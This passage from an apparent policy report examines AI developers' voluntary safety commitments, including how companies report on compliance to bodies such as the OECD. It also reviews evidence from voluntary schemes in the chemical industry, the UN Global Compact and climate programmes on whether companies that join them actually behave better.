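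Some members of Congress disagreed. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, thought rules the industry was willing to impose on itself could lead to some form of certification. His colleague Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing of models before release.

The public record from that day does not show a developer using the Accord to oppose a law. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the Accord a start. Zuckerberg's role is still awkward, because he drafted the text after a conversation with Johnson, who then presented it as the alternative to legislation. A company doesn't have to make that argument itself if it can give a politician the document. Nothing Zuckerberg said in public that day establishes whether he wanted that outcome.

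### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would override some state laws and require no licence for the evaluators who examined models. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

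Anthropic proposed a law that would bind its competitors as well as itself, and it did not cite a promise it had already made, so the proposal was not deflection in the strict sense. Its effect on the states could still be similar to that of deflection, or greater. When Congress expressly overrides a state law, the state can no longer enforce it, and the federal replacement need not be equivalent. Under the recognition clauses, by contrast, a state compares the federal standard with its own and keeps the power to punish a breach.

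The case for one national law is reasonable. The three states have different reporting deadlines and audit rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine noted that developers have to follow all three states' laws. But the laws share a template, and their clauses on federal standards were meant to reduce this problem. Morrison Foerster thinks these clauses may also make a court less likely to find that a future federal law implicitly overrides the state laws, since a developer that follows the federal rules can satisfy both.

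Even a much tougher federal bill might not have qualified under those clauses. The normal deadline for reporting incidents in Warner's bill was twice as long as California's and ten times as long as Illinois's. If Congress passed such a bill without overriding state law, developers would probably still have to meet the states' deadlines. Developers therefore have a reason to want an override, which the states have a reason to resist.

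How to judge Anthropic's answer depends on the rewritten text. Drafts are sometimes imprecise, and the company had no reason to perfect the wording of one it didn't expect anyone to publish. The answer will look sincere if the new version overrides only state rules that the federal law matches, but much less so if the override stays broad and the federal duties stay light.

### Developers that supported binding rules

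Anthropic is the best counterexample to the claim that developers use voluntary commitments to avoid legislation. In 2025 it was in almost the same position as OpenAI, having signed the EU code and agreed to federal testing. Either commitment would have excused it from California's requirements under Lehane's proposal. It still endorsed SB 53 that September, before the bill became law. A company's existing commitments therefore don't determine how it will respond to a new law.

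Endorsing SB 53 was easy for Anthropic in one respect, because it already published a safety framework, while competitors that did not would have had to change more. Anthropic had more to lose by opposing SB 3444, which offered it protection from enormous claims.

OpenAI's record has also become harder to summarise. In 2025, the *Safe Harbor Trap* essay criticised the company for wanting federal rules to replace state ones without ever having set out what a federal law should contain. A year later, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the developer most supportive of bipartisan talks on legislation in the Senate Commerce Committee. This is some evidence that it sincerely preferred national rules. But a developer can support "binding rules" that are very weak, and Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical of the talks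 because they feared the industry would be left to police itself.

General appeals for regulation are even weaker evidence. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's urgent warnings met resistance in Washington in mid-September. An executive who calls for regulation when neither the president nor the leaders of Congress intend to act takes little risk. A company's support for a specific bill, with published text and a chance of passing, is stronger evidence.

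### Telling mutual recognition from deflection

A request to count one framework towards another is an honest request for recognition if it meets three conditions, all of which the driving licence illustrates reasonably well.

The framework a company cites must have equivalent content for each duty the company wants to avoid. The EU code could substitute for a Californian duty to assess catastrophic risks, but not for a duty to publish the assessment. CAISI's tests could substitute for other tests of the same dangers. If two frameworks partly overlap, the authority should excuse the company from only the overlapping part, as California did with incident reports.

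The company must also prove that it complies with the framework it cites, because a signature proves only that it has joined. Proof could be a filed incident report, an independent audit, or a regulator's finding, and the authority that grants the exemption should be able to see it. California's clause is imperfect here because the state might never receive the federal reports.

Finally, an authority must be able to act if the company breaks the framework it relied on. Ideally, the authority that granted the exemption can do this, since it can't count on another government to protect its residents. All three state laws meet this condition. The letter's rule would have left California dependent on the European Commission or on a federal office with no power to punish a breach, and the Accord has no enforcer.

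These conditions test a proposed rule but don't reveal why a company proposed it. OpenAI may have sincerely believed that the EU and the federal government would do California's job better. A legislature can learn more about the motive by offering the company a version of the exemption that meets all three conditions. A company that mainly wants to avoid filing the same report twice loses little by accepting. It might still refuse for a good reason, such as the risk that two governments will fine it for one mistake, but legislators can address that by requiring any second fine to take the first into account. If the company still insists that its signature should be enough, avoiding duplication is no longer a plausible motive.

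## What companies report about keeping their commitments

A legislature that wants proof of compliance before it exempts a company from a new rule will often find none. Most forums ask companies to publish something about their models or plans, but hardly any ask them to show that they kept their commitments.

| Forum | What a signatory reports | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
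| White House (2023) | A report on each major new model | The public | The report |
| G7 code (2023) | Answers to an OECD questionnaire, if it chooses to file | The OECD | All the answers |
| Seoul (2024) | A safety framework, and reasons for later changes | The public | The framework, without sensitive details |
| US testing agreements | Access to models | CAISI, the federal testing office | Whatever the office or company releases |
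| EU safety chapter (2025) | Framework, model reports, serious incidents | The AI Office | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| New Delhi (2026) | Aggregated data on how people use its systems | The public | The data |
| Accord (2026) | Findings of its internal team and auditor | A committee of its own board | Nothing, unless the company chooses |

In AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, signatories accept that their approaches "may evolve" and commit to publicly explaining any change and the reasons for it. Anthropic met this commitment in February 2026, when it removed its general promise to pause.

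### Who reports to the OECD

The OECD's questionnaire on the G7 code, launched in February 2025, is the closest thing these forums have to a regular compliance report. The OECD publishes all answers in full but does not verify them. Its disclaimer states that taking part does not amount to compliance with other frameworks, so a company has no good basis for citing its report to seek an exemption from a state law.

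By 19 November 2026 the register held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed in both years. Google filed in 2025, and an unnamed American entry from 2026 is probably also Google's. Amazon's only report is dated 31 October, although it had pledged to join the first round, due on 15 April 2025, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Amazon broke no rule, because the OECD (2026) accepts reports at any time and only invites companies to update them each year.

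Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Mistral have never filed a report with the OECD. They may think a report brings them little benefit, or they may not want to give critics more to quote. They are unlikely to be avoiding scrutiny by the OECD, since it doesn't check the answers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu haven't filed either, but they may not be eligible. A company has to be based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or a place that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China probably meets none of these conditions.

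In May 2026 the OECD introduced a simpler form to attract smaller organisations. The register now includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school, which appears in both years. Wider participation may help those organisations improve their procedures, but it does little to help anyone compare frontier developers.

### What the answers contain

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the 24 reports filed under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) by late November 2025. It also draws on interviews with people who had designed or used the framework, and on 110 survey responses. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and about a third relied heavily on links to other documents. Most organisations described their procedures without making clear which were in use and which were planned. Few gave figures, such as error rates, that would help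 a reader judge whether a safety test worked.

Bogen and colleagues attributed the lack of detail partly to the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something but not how. They also suspected that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail because they prefer to direct readers to documents they control, even though they have the staff to give more.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is ten pages long, compared with 23 for Amazon's. When asked how it tests whether a model is fit to leave development, Anthropic referred readers to a section of its online Transparency Hub. This avoids repetition, but Anthropic can edit the hub at any time, so later readers may not be able to tell what Anthropic was reporting in April 2025.

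The new form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, replaces many open questions with tick boxes. This makes answers easier to compare but can hide large differences. A developer can tick "independent third-party red teaming" whether it hires one contractor for a day or gives several teams access for months. But the form also requires written answers on how a company sets thresholds for unreasonable risk and who has the authority to deploy a model. If companies don't reply with links, those questions should produce more useful answers than the old ones.

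### Sixteen companies and the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed all 16 companies that had made the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the text. A company got a point for an indicator if, by 31 December 2024, it had published enough evidence that it had done what the phrase described. Press reports, leaks and outside analysis did not count.

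Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 decisions in all. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. They call the level of agreement substantial, though two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest with 13% (4 points). Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

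| Commitment | Average score | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies with no such models still got the points |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Two showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum; two shared information with the government |
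| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | None showed that it helped citizens understand the technology |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The average score for model weights is uncertain because Wang and colleagues give 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. Scoring one company, Palantir, zero in one calculation and full marks in the other would produce exactly this gap, and Palantir's score differs in the same way between the paper's text and its tables. The commitment has the lowest average on either figure.

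The row on public reporting is the study's best evidence of selective disclosure. Every company described its main model's capabilities, which it would also want customers to know about, but only five published safety evaluations. Public reporting was also the only commitment in which companies had promised to publish anything.

#### What the scores can't show

A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public proof that a company kept its promise, though it may have done so. This distinction matters most for model weights, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this but think most companies could say more without added risk, since some already do. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had a programme to detect insider threats.

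Companies can also get points without doing anything new. A company that made no audio or image models could receive four points for marking audio and images, as many as Apple received in total. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues gave credit for good steps even when a company's other conduct undermined those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

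The study has no comparison group and no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show what the companies would have done without the pledge. Some of them were probably red-teaming their models already.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum may have helped its members score higher, since it publishes technical guidance on commitments like these. But its members are also the largest developers of frontier models, with the most safety staff and the most to report, so they might have scored just as well without it. Membership also earned companies a point, because Wang and colleagues gave one for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks and largely relied on Frontier Model Forum membership to decide who qualified.

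Companies sometimes described their compliance more favorably than the researchers scored it. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers wanted evidence that it had shared more than what was public. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws but did not make clear that the rewards covered its AI systems.

#### What has changed since 2024

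These scores are now two years old, and some would be different today. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, which they earned through their testing agreements. Google and Microsoft have since made similar agreements, so they would probably get the point today. California, New York and Illinois have also made it compulsory for the largest developers to publish some information.

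Outsiders still know little about how companies protect model weights. The Future of Life Institute left spending on this protection out of its 2026 assessment because companies rarely disclose it. The AI Office should know more, since signatories to the EU safety chapter must describe their security measures to it.

### Missing the Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025) released a report from its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 19 February, days after the summit, and found that most of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

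This finding combines very different kinds of failure. A company that published nothing clearly missed the deadline. Meta had published a framework that month and xAI had published a draft, so their shortcomings were in the documents' contents. Grading the contents requires more judgement, because the Seoul text leaves so much for each company to decide.

More companies published frameworks later, but many did not. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 companies with published policies in December 2025, while 20 had made the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu had still not published one in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. Mistral may have given a framework to the AI Office as a signatory of the EU code, but the Seoul commitments require it to publish one.

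### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts assigned the grades using evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly public documents, along with answers to a 35-question survey. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas.

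The best overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic. The table sets the grades beside Wang and colleagues' scores and the OECD's register.

| Developer | White House score, end of 2024 | OECD reports | Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 2025, 2026 | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2025, 2026 | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 2025, probably 2026 | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 2025, 2026 | Not graded |
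| Amazon | 67% | 2025 | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | None | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | None | Not graded |
| xAI | Not scored | None | F |
| Mistral | Not scored | None | F |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | None | F |
| Alibaba | Not scored | None | D− |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not scored | None | D− |

(The Index gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text, for the same score of 2.28.)

The three columns show roughly similar results, but all of them depend on what companies choose to publish, so a careful but secretive company would do badly in each. The experts had less evidence about Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral because these companies did not answer the survey, although xAI had answered for earlier editions. All four received a D− or an F, as did Zhipu, which did answer.

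The Index is also a poor measure of whether companies keep their promises, because it mixes conduct with signatures and opinions. Its indicators include whether a company signed the EU code, answered the institute's own survey, and endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could keep every commitment and still score badly on the last indicator. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks, and that several of the experts share its concerns. A panel with other views might have given every company higher grades, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the grades.

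#### Withdrawn promises and paid testers

The experts concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The changes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are clear from their policies. The finding on Meta is more doubtful because METR still found a firm promise to stop in Meta's framework in December 2025. Meta may have revised the framework after that.

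The experts also found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their outside testers. Payment alone doesn't discredit the results, but if the developer also chooses the testers, the arrangement resembles the old audits in Gujarat.

#### Mistral's objection

Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open models. Mistral publishes its model weights, so customers can decide how to adapt a model and which safety controls to add. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that independent scrutiny of open models is the remedy.

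This objection is fair for some of the indicators. One indicator, for example, is whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. This might explain part of Mistral's low score. It doesn't explain the missing safety framework, because a company that publishes weights can still publish a framework or a whistleblowing policy. Alibaba, Zhipu and Meta have also released open models, and all three got better grades than Mistral.

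### Safety reports that came late

A company can have a good general record and still fail to report on an important model. Google scored six of the seven points for public reporting in Wang and colleagues' study at the end of 2024. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. OpenAI had released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, before publishing the tool's safety report. Meta published a report on Llama 4, but critics found it short and lacking in detail.

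Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune that these failures were particularly disappointing because the companies had promised such reports to the Biden administration and under the G7 code. The companies may not have broken the White House commitments, which set no deadline for publication and cover only models beyond the "current" industry frontier. If "current" refers to July 2023, the promise clearly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, but if it refers to the date of each release, Google had to publish a report only if the model beat every rival. Either way, a safety report is much less useful to customers and researchers if it arrives after people have started using the model.

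Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) appeared nine days after Fortune's article. In that first round of reporting, companies could choose whether to describe particular models or their practices in general. A general description can be accurate and still omit a model that was an exception.

### OpenAI's answers in two forums

OpenAI filed its first OECD report, the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), in the same month that it released the second version of its Preparedness Framework, the safety framework it maintains under the Seoul commitments. Readers can therefore compare the report with that framework and with what others later learned about the company's testing.

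| Subject | What OpenAI told the OECD | What other sources add |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | "High" capability requires safeguards before release, "Critical" capability before further development | The framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards, on conditions, if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
| Persuasion | It bans the use of its tools for political campaigning and disrupts covert influence operations | The framework no longer tracks persuasion as a severe risk |
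| Outside testing | More than 100 outside testers tried GPT-4o, some for months before release | By 2026, it had disclosed that outside testing finished only after some broad internal use |
| Publishing results | It includes outside assessors' findings in its model reports "where possible and relevant" | It published the Deep Research report after release |

OpenAI's answer on dangerous models matches the framework but leaves out the clause about rivals, the part a critic would most want to see. However, the OECD did not ask about competitors, and OpenAI named the framework in its answer, so a reader could find the clause there. The OECD report also leaves out that OpenAI had just removed persuasion from the framework.

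The answers on testing are harder to compare because the OECD asked how a company decides a model is ready to move beyond development, while OpenAI described what it does before public release. A company can test a model thoroughly before release and still let its staff use it widely before the tests are finished. A model with access to the company's own systems could cause harm during that internal use. The disclosure also came a year later, so OpenAI may have changed its practice in between.

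OpenAI's answers in the table leave out less flattering details that were, or later became, available elsewhere. This is a mild form of selective disclosure, and none of the answers is shown to be false.

OpenAI was also the only company in the Safety Index to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before broad internal use. Other companies may do the same as OpenAI, or worse, but they avoided this criticism by saying nothing. If companies can choose which questions to answer, the most candid one may look worse than its rivals. Requiring every developer to answer the same question would remove that disadvantage.

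### Three changes to the design of commitments

Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state precisely both the goal and the evidence that would prove a company had met it. They also recommend that commitments fit each company's role and let the public check the results. Rishi Bommasani, one of the four authors, was also involved in the EU code, although the paper describes the two projects as unrelated.

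The EU code and the state laws set clear deadlines for reporting incidents but aren't precise about how much risk is too much. The Accord sets a date for hiring an auditor but doesn't define what the auditor must find before a company can claim to have kept its commitments.

The EU code and the state laws also reserve their heaviest duties for certain developers, whereas the Accord's commitments are the same for the chipmaker Nvidia as for OpenAI. Voluntary commitments can be tailored to each company, as an earlier White House text on combating image-based sexual abuse shows. Wang and colleagues noted that in those 2024 commitments, Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties because they run different kinds of platforms.

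The public can check compliance more easily under the state laws, where companies publish their frameworks, than under the EU code, whose signatories report mainly to the AI Office. The Accord requires no public report on compliance.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did about each part of it. For the Accord, that would be the end of March 2027. By then each signatory should have an auditor and a set of minimum standards, so it could publish the auditor's name, the standards and any findings that would not help an attacker. The Accord's text does not prohibit a company from publishing this on its own.

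## Whether firms that join voluntary schemes behave better

A company can publish every report it promised and still run its business as it did before. Researchers call this decoupling, a lasting gap between what an organisation has formally adopted and what it does. A short delay while managers implement a new policy doesn't count, and neither does signing only part of a code, since a company may comply with the part it signed. Garst, Blok and Omta (2024), in *Changing the rules of the game*, distinguish three types of adopter. Symbolic adopters join a scheme and change nothing, selective adopters comply for a few of their products, and substantive adopters comply for most.

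To detect decoupling, researchers need evidence of a company's conduct other than its own claims to behave well. They have found this evidence mainly in pollution records, accident reports and the files of rating agencies.

### Why a raw comparison misleads

Firms that join a scheme usually differ from other firms before they join. Suppose the plants of future members emit 120 tonnes of a pollutant a year and other plants emit 80. Five years after the scheme starts, members emit 100 tonnes and the others 60. Both groups cut their emissions by 20 tonnes, so the scheme probably did nothing. Someone who looked only at the final year would think the scheme had made members dirtier, and someone who looked only at members would credit it with their whole cut.

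Comparing the changes in this way still fails if members would have changed at a different pace from non-members even without joining. A firm may join because it finds its pollution hard to reduce and wants advice, or because it has already ordered cleaner equipment.

Economists therefore look for something that makes a firm more likely to join but has no other effect on the plant they are studying. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of a study of American chemical plants. Pressure from regulators in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join a scheme, and its Louisiana plant would then be included even though regulators there had done nothing new. If plants like the one in Louisiana pollute less than similar plants outside the scheme, the scheme is the likely cause. The method assumes that Dow doesn't respond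 to the pressure by adopting a cleaner process in New Jersey and copying it in Louisiana.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care and required its members to take part. The program's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies had to show "ongoing reduction" of waste, and using less office paper arguably met that requirement. Each company assessed itself every year, and the association never expelled a company for falling short.

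King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took emissions data from a federal register, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Firms were more likely to be members of the voluntary scheme if they polluted more than their peers, were large, or had well-known names.

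Members did not improve faster than other firms after joining. King and Lenox estimated that non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about two. In some of their tests, members improved significantly more slowly than comparable firms. The difference was not significant when they compared each firm only with itself over time, but that test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that they found no benefit and only weak evidence of harm.

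The industry's toxic emissions nevertheless fell by nearly half over the period. The association could have cited that figure truthfully, and without a comparison group, readers would have had little reason to doubt that Responsible Care was working.

Four later studies used more data or looked at other outcomes. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) is the final version of the study with the Dow example, and *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined accidents. The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) tested how this affected emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li,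 Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) tested how it affected accidents. All four studies compared members' plants with other American chemical plants.

| Study | Sample | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Pollution, weighted by toxicity | 15.9% higher under Responsible Care |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Accidents | 2.99 fewer per 100 plants a year (69.3%), or 0.66 fewer by another method |
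| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Emissions after certification | None detectable |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Accidents after certification | Not statistically significant |

An increase of 15.9% is large. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4% a year, so joining would have cancelled roughly four years of progress. The early version, which used a smaller sample, found no average reduction, and found increases of 7 to 9% in only some of its tests. We can therefore be fairly confident that the scheme did not reduce pollution in those years, but less confident about how much harm it did.

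The accident study is the best evidence in the scheme's favour. It covers almost the same plants and the same years, and even its lower estimate implies savings of $180 million a year. One possible reason for the contrast is that an explosion wrecks a company's own plant and injures its own staff, whereas neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution. Members may have taken more of the scheme's advice where they stood to gain from it.

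More surprisingly, neither emissions nor accidents measurably improved after Responsible Care adopted certification by impartial auditors. Andrew King, who co-wrote the original study, argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes need outside pressure and impartial checks on compliance, often by third parties. An early draft of the emissions study found a benefit, which other researchers cited, but that finding isn't in the published version. Auditors in this scheme certify that a company has a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but they don't require any particular level of emissions, so a plant can pass without becoming cleaner. In the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, auditors measured the pollution itself.

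### Where certified schemes did better

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, has a better record. A facility needs an outside audit to get the certificate and another each year to keep it. *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints* (Thrall, 2021) cites a finding by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash that certified American facilities were more likely to comply with environmental law. In later work, Potoski and Prakash found that in countries with weak regulation, air pollution fell as more facilities became certified.

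Other results are less favourable. *“Bluewashing” the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) reviews earlier research, in which one study linked certification to lower emissions, another found no effect on environmental performance, and a British study found no improvement in how well facilities met their regulators' demands.

ISO 14001 and Responsible Care have similar requirements, so the audits alone can't explain why ISO 14001 seems to have done better. Facilities choose whether to seek ISO certification, whereas the chemical association imposed certification on all its members. Well-run plants may be more likely to volunteer, and statistical adjustments may not fully correct for this. It is also possible that certification changes conduct only when managers wanted it.

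### What members of the UN Global Compact improved

The United Nations launched its Global Compact in 2000. To join, a company sends a letter from its chief executive supporting principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. It must then report its progress each year. The UN doesn't verify the reports. The Compact's founders intended members to improve by learning from one another.

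Berliner and Prakash tested this on 2,950 publicly traded American firms from 2000 to 2010, using ratings from an agency that recorded "strengths" and "concerns" separately. A firm could earn a strength for having a recycling programme or a human rights policy, whether or not it worked. Concerns included hazardous waste, heavy emissions and labour abuses among suppliers, which usually cost more to put right. Earlier research had found that the environmental concerns recorded for a firm were related to its actual pollution, but the strengths were not.

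Joining was associated with about 1.1 more strengths and 0.5 more concerns per firm, relative to the change at other firms over the same years. The pattern held, with smaller effects, when Berliner and Prakash compared members only with firms of similar size and profit in the same sector. Members improved in areas where improvement was cheap but got worse where it was expensive, which is close to the definition of decoupling.

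However, only 42 of the firms were members. Also, a rating agency can record a labour scandal only if somebody has noticed it. Joining a UN initiative may attract journalists and campaigners, so that the agency records more concerns about members even if their conduct doesn't change. Berliner and Prakash tried to correct for this and still found more concerns about members, but the result was weaker, and their method could not adjust for every difference between firms.

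Their sample also left out privately held companies. *Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?* used worldwide data on harmful incidents from 2007 to 2015 and found that privately held firms had significantly fewer incidents after they joined the Compact, while publicly traded firms did not. The Compact therefore seems to have reduced incidents at some member firms, though the reason for the difference between the two groups is uncertain.

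Thrall measured whether large multinationals answer in public when campaigners accuse them of abuses, which takes more effort than adopting a policy but less than a major reform. Members of the Compact were 14.6 percentage points more likely to answer than other firms, with a margin of error from about 5 to 24 points. This openness is a real gain for the people making the accusations, but membership also gave firms something respectable to say in their defence. Members often mentioned their link with the UN in these answers even when it had nothing to do with the complaint.

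#### Expelling members that don't report

The Compact expels companies for failing to report, and for many years that was its only regular sanction. Members originally had four years to report before expulsion, which the UN shortened to two in 2009. Rasche (2015) counted 984 expulsions between January and October 2015, almost as many as the 1,072 companies that joined. *A Resource Dependence Perspective on Delistings from the United Nations Global Compact* (2018) covered 15,853 participants and found that small and medium-sized firms were more likely to be expelled than large or publicly traded ones.

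*The Penalization of Non-Communicating UN Global Compact's Companies by Investors* found that companies lost an average of 1.6% of their market value, relative to what overall market movements would predict, in the five trading days around when the UN Global Compact listed them as failing to report.

These studies show which companies leave and what they lose by leaving, but they don't measure whether the threat of expulsion made any company behave better. The threat gives companies a reason to file a report. A large polluter with a competent reporting department can therefore stay in the Compact indefinitely, while a small firm with a clean record can't stay if it has nobody to write the report.

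### Climate promises and selective figures

Two studies of American electricity companies show how joining late and reporting selectively can leave a climate promise with little effect. Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho (2010) examined Climate Challenge, a programme that the US Department of Energy and the utilities set up in the mid-1990s to limit greenhouse gases. Members as a group did not reduce their emissions significantly more than non-members. Early joiners, which faced more political pressure in their home states, made larger reductions, but later joiners did little.

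Eun-Hee Kim and Thomas Lyon (2011) studied a voluntary federal registry of greenhouse gas reductions. Utilities could report individual projects instead of their total emissions. A utility could truthfully register a reduction if one project saved a million tonnes, even if growth elsewhere in the company added three million. Kim and Lyon compared the entries with actual emissions and found that participants' combined emissions rose while they reported reductions. Emissions fell among utilities that did not participate.

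Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou (2016) studied whether 4,750 public companies from 45 countries disclosed their environmental damage selectively between 2004 and 2007. They compared the share of environmental indicators each company disclosed with the share of its environmental damage that those indicators covered. A company that published eight out of ten indicators would look open even if those eight accounted for only 30% of its damage.

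The dirtiest companies were less likely than others to disclose selectively, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny. Campaigners and journalists probably already knew where to look. The study can't prove that scrutiny caused the difference, but it suggests that a company is more likely to leave out an awkward figure if nobody is expecting it. That fits the gaps in what companies published under the White House commitments on AI.

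### Leaving when the promise becomes costly

A firm that leaves a scheme is more honest than one that decouples, because outsiders can see that it has dropped its promise. Banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in 2021 with the UN's support and pledged to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. US Republican politicians accused such alliances of organising a boycott of fossil fuel companies, which might break competition law, and several states opened investigations.

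Goldman Sachs left the alliance in December 2024, and the five other largest American banks followed within about a month, just before President Trump returned to office. Most said they would pursue their climate goals independently, and they did not publicly blame politics. Goldman pointed to the sustainability rules that regulators were imposing on it anyway, which resembles deflection, although those rules at least were binding. The remaining members relaxed the alliance's targets in April 2025. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer, and Barclays said that with most global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. The alliance closed in October.

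The timing suggests that political and legal pressure is the most plausible reason the first banks left, and later banks left partly because the first ones had. The departures don't show whether the banks kept their promises as members or lent differently afterwards.

Firms leave a scheme more slowly when nobody organises against it. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why do investment companies abandon sustainability* describes a study of 1,280 fund companies that signed the UN-supported Principles for Responsible Investment. Between 2006 and 2021, 125 of them left.

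Companies can also withdraw from a scheme gradually. Garst and colleagues studied 76 firms that used a Dutch label for healthier food between 2006 and 2015. When the label's owners revised its standards, some products no longer qualified. Firms that had lost certificates went on to certify a smaller share of their products than firms that hadn't. The researchers had expected firms to improve the products and have them certified again, since shoppers could see whether the label was there. They suspect that shoppers rarely notice when a label disappears.

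### How far the findings apply to AI

The pollution studies were possible because federal law required American plants to report their releases of the same chemicals every year, whether or not they had joined a scheme. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Most evidence about AI risks comes from the developers themselves, so researchers can't yet estimate how much safer or more dangerous a developer became after signing. The percentages from the chemical industry can't be applied to AI developers. Neither can the finding that dirtier firms joined, because all eight American developers compared earlier signed the Seoul commitments.

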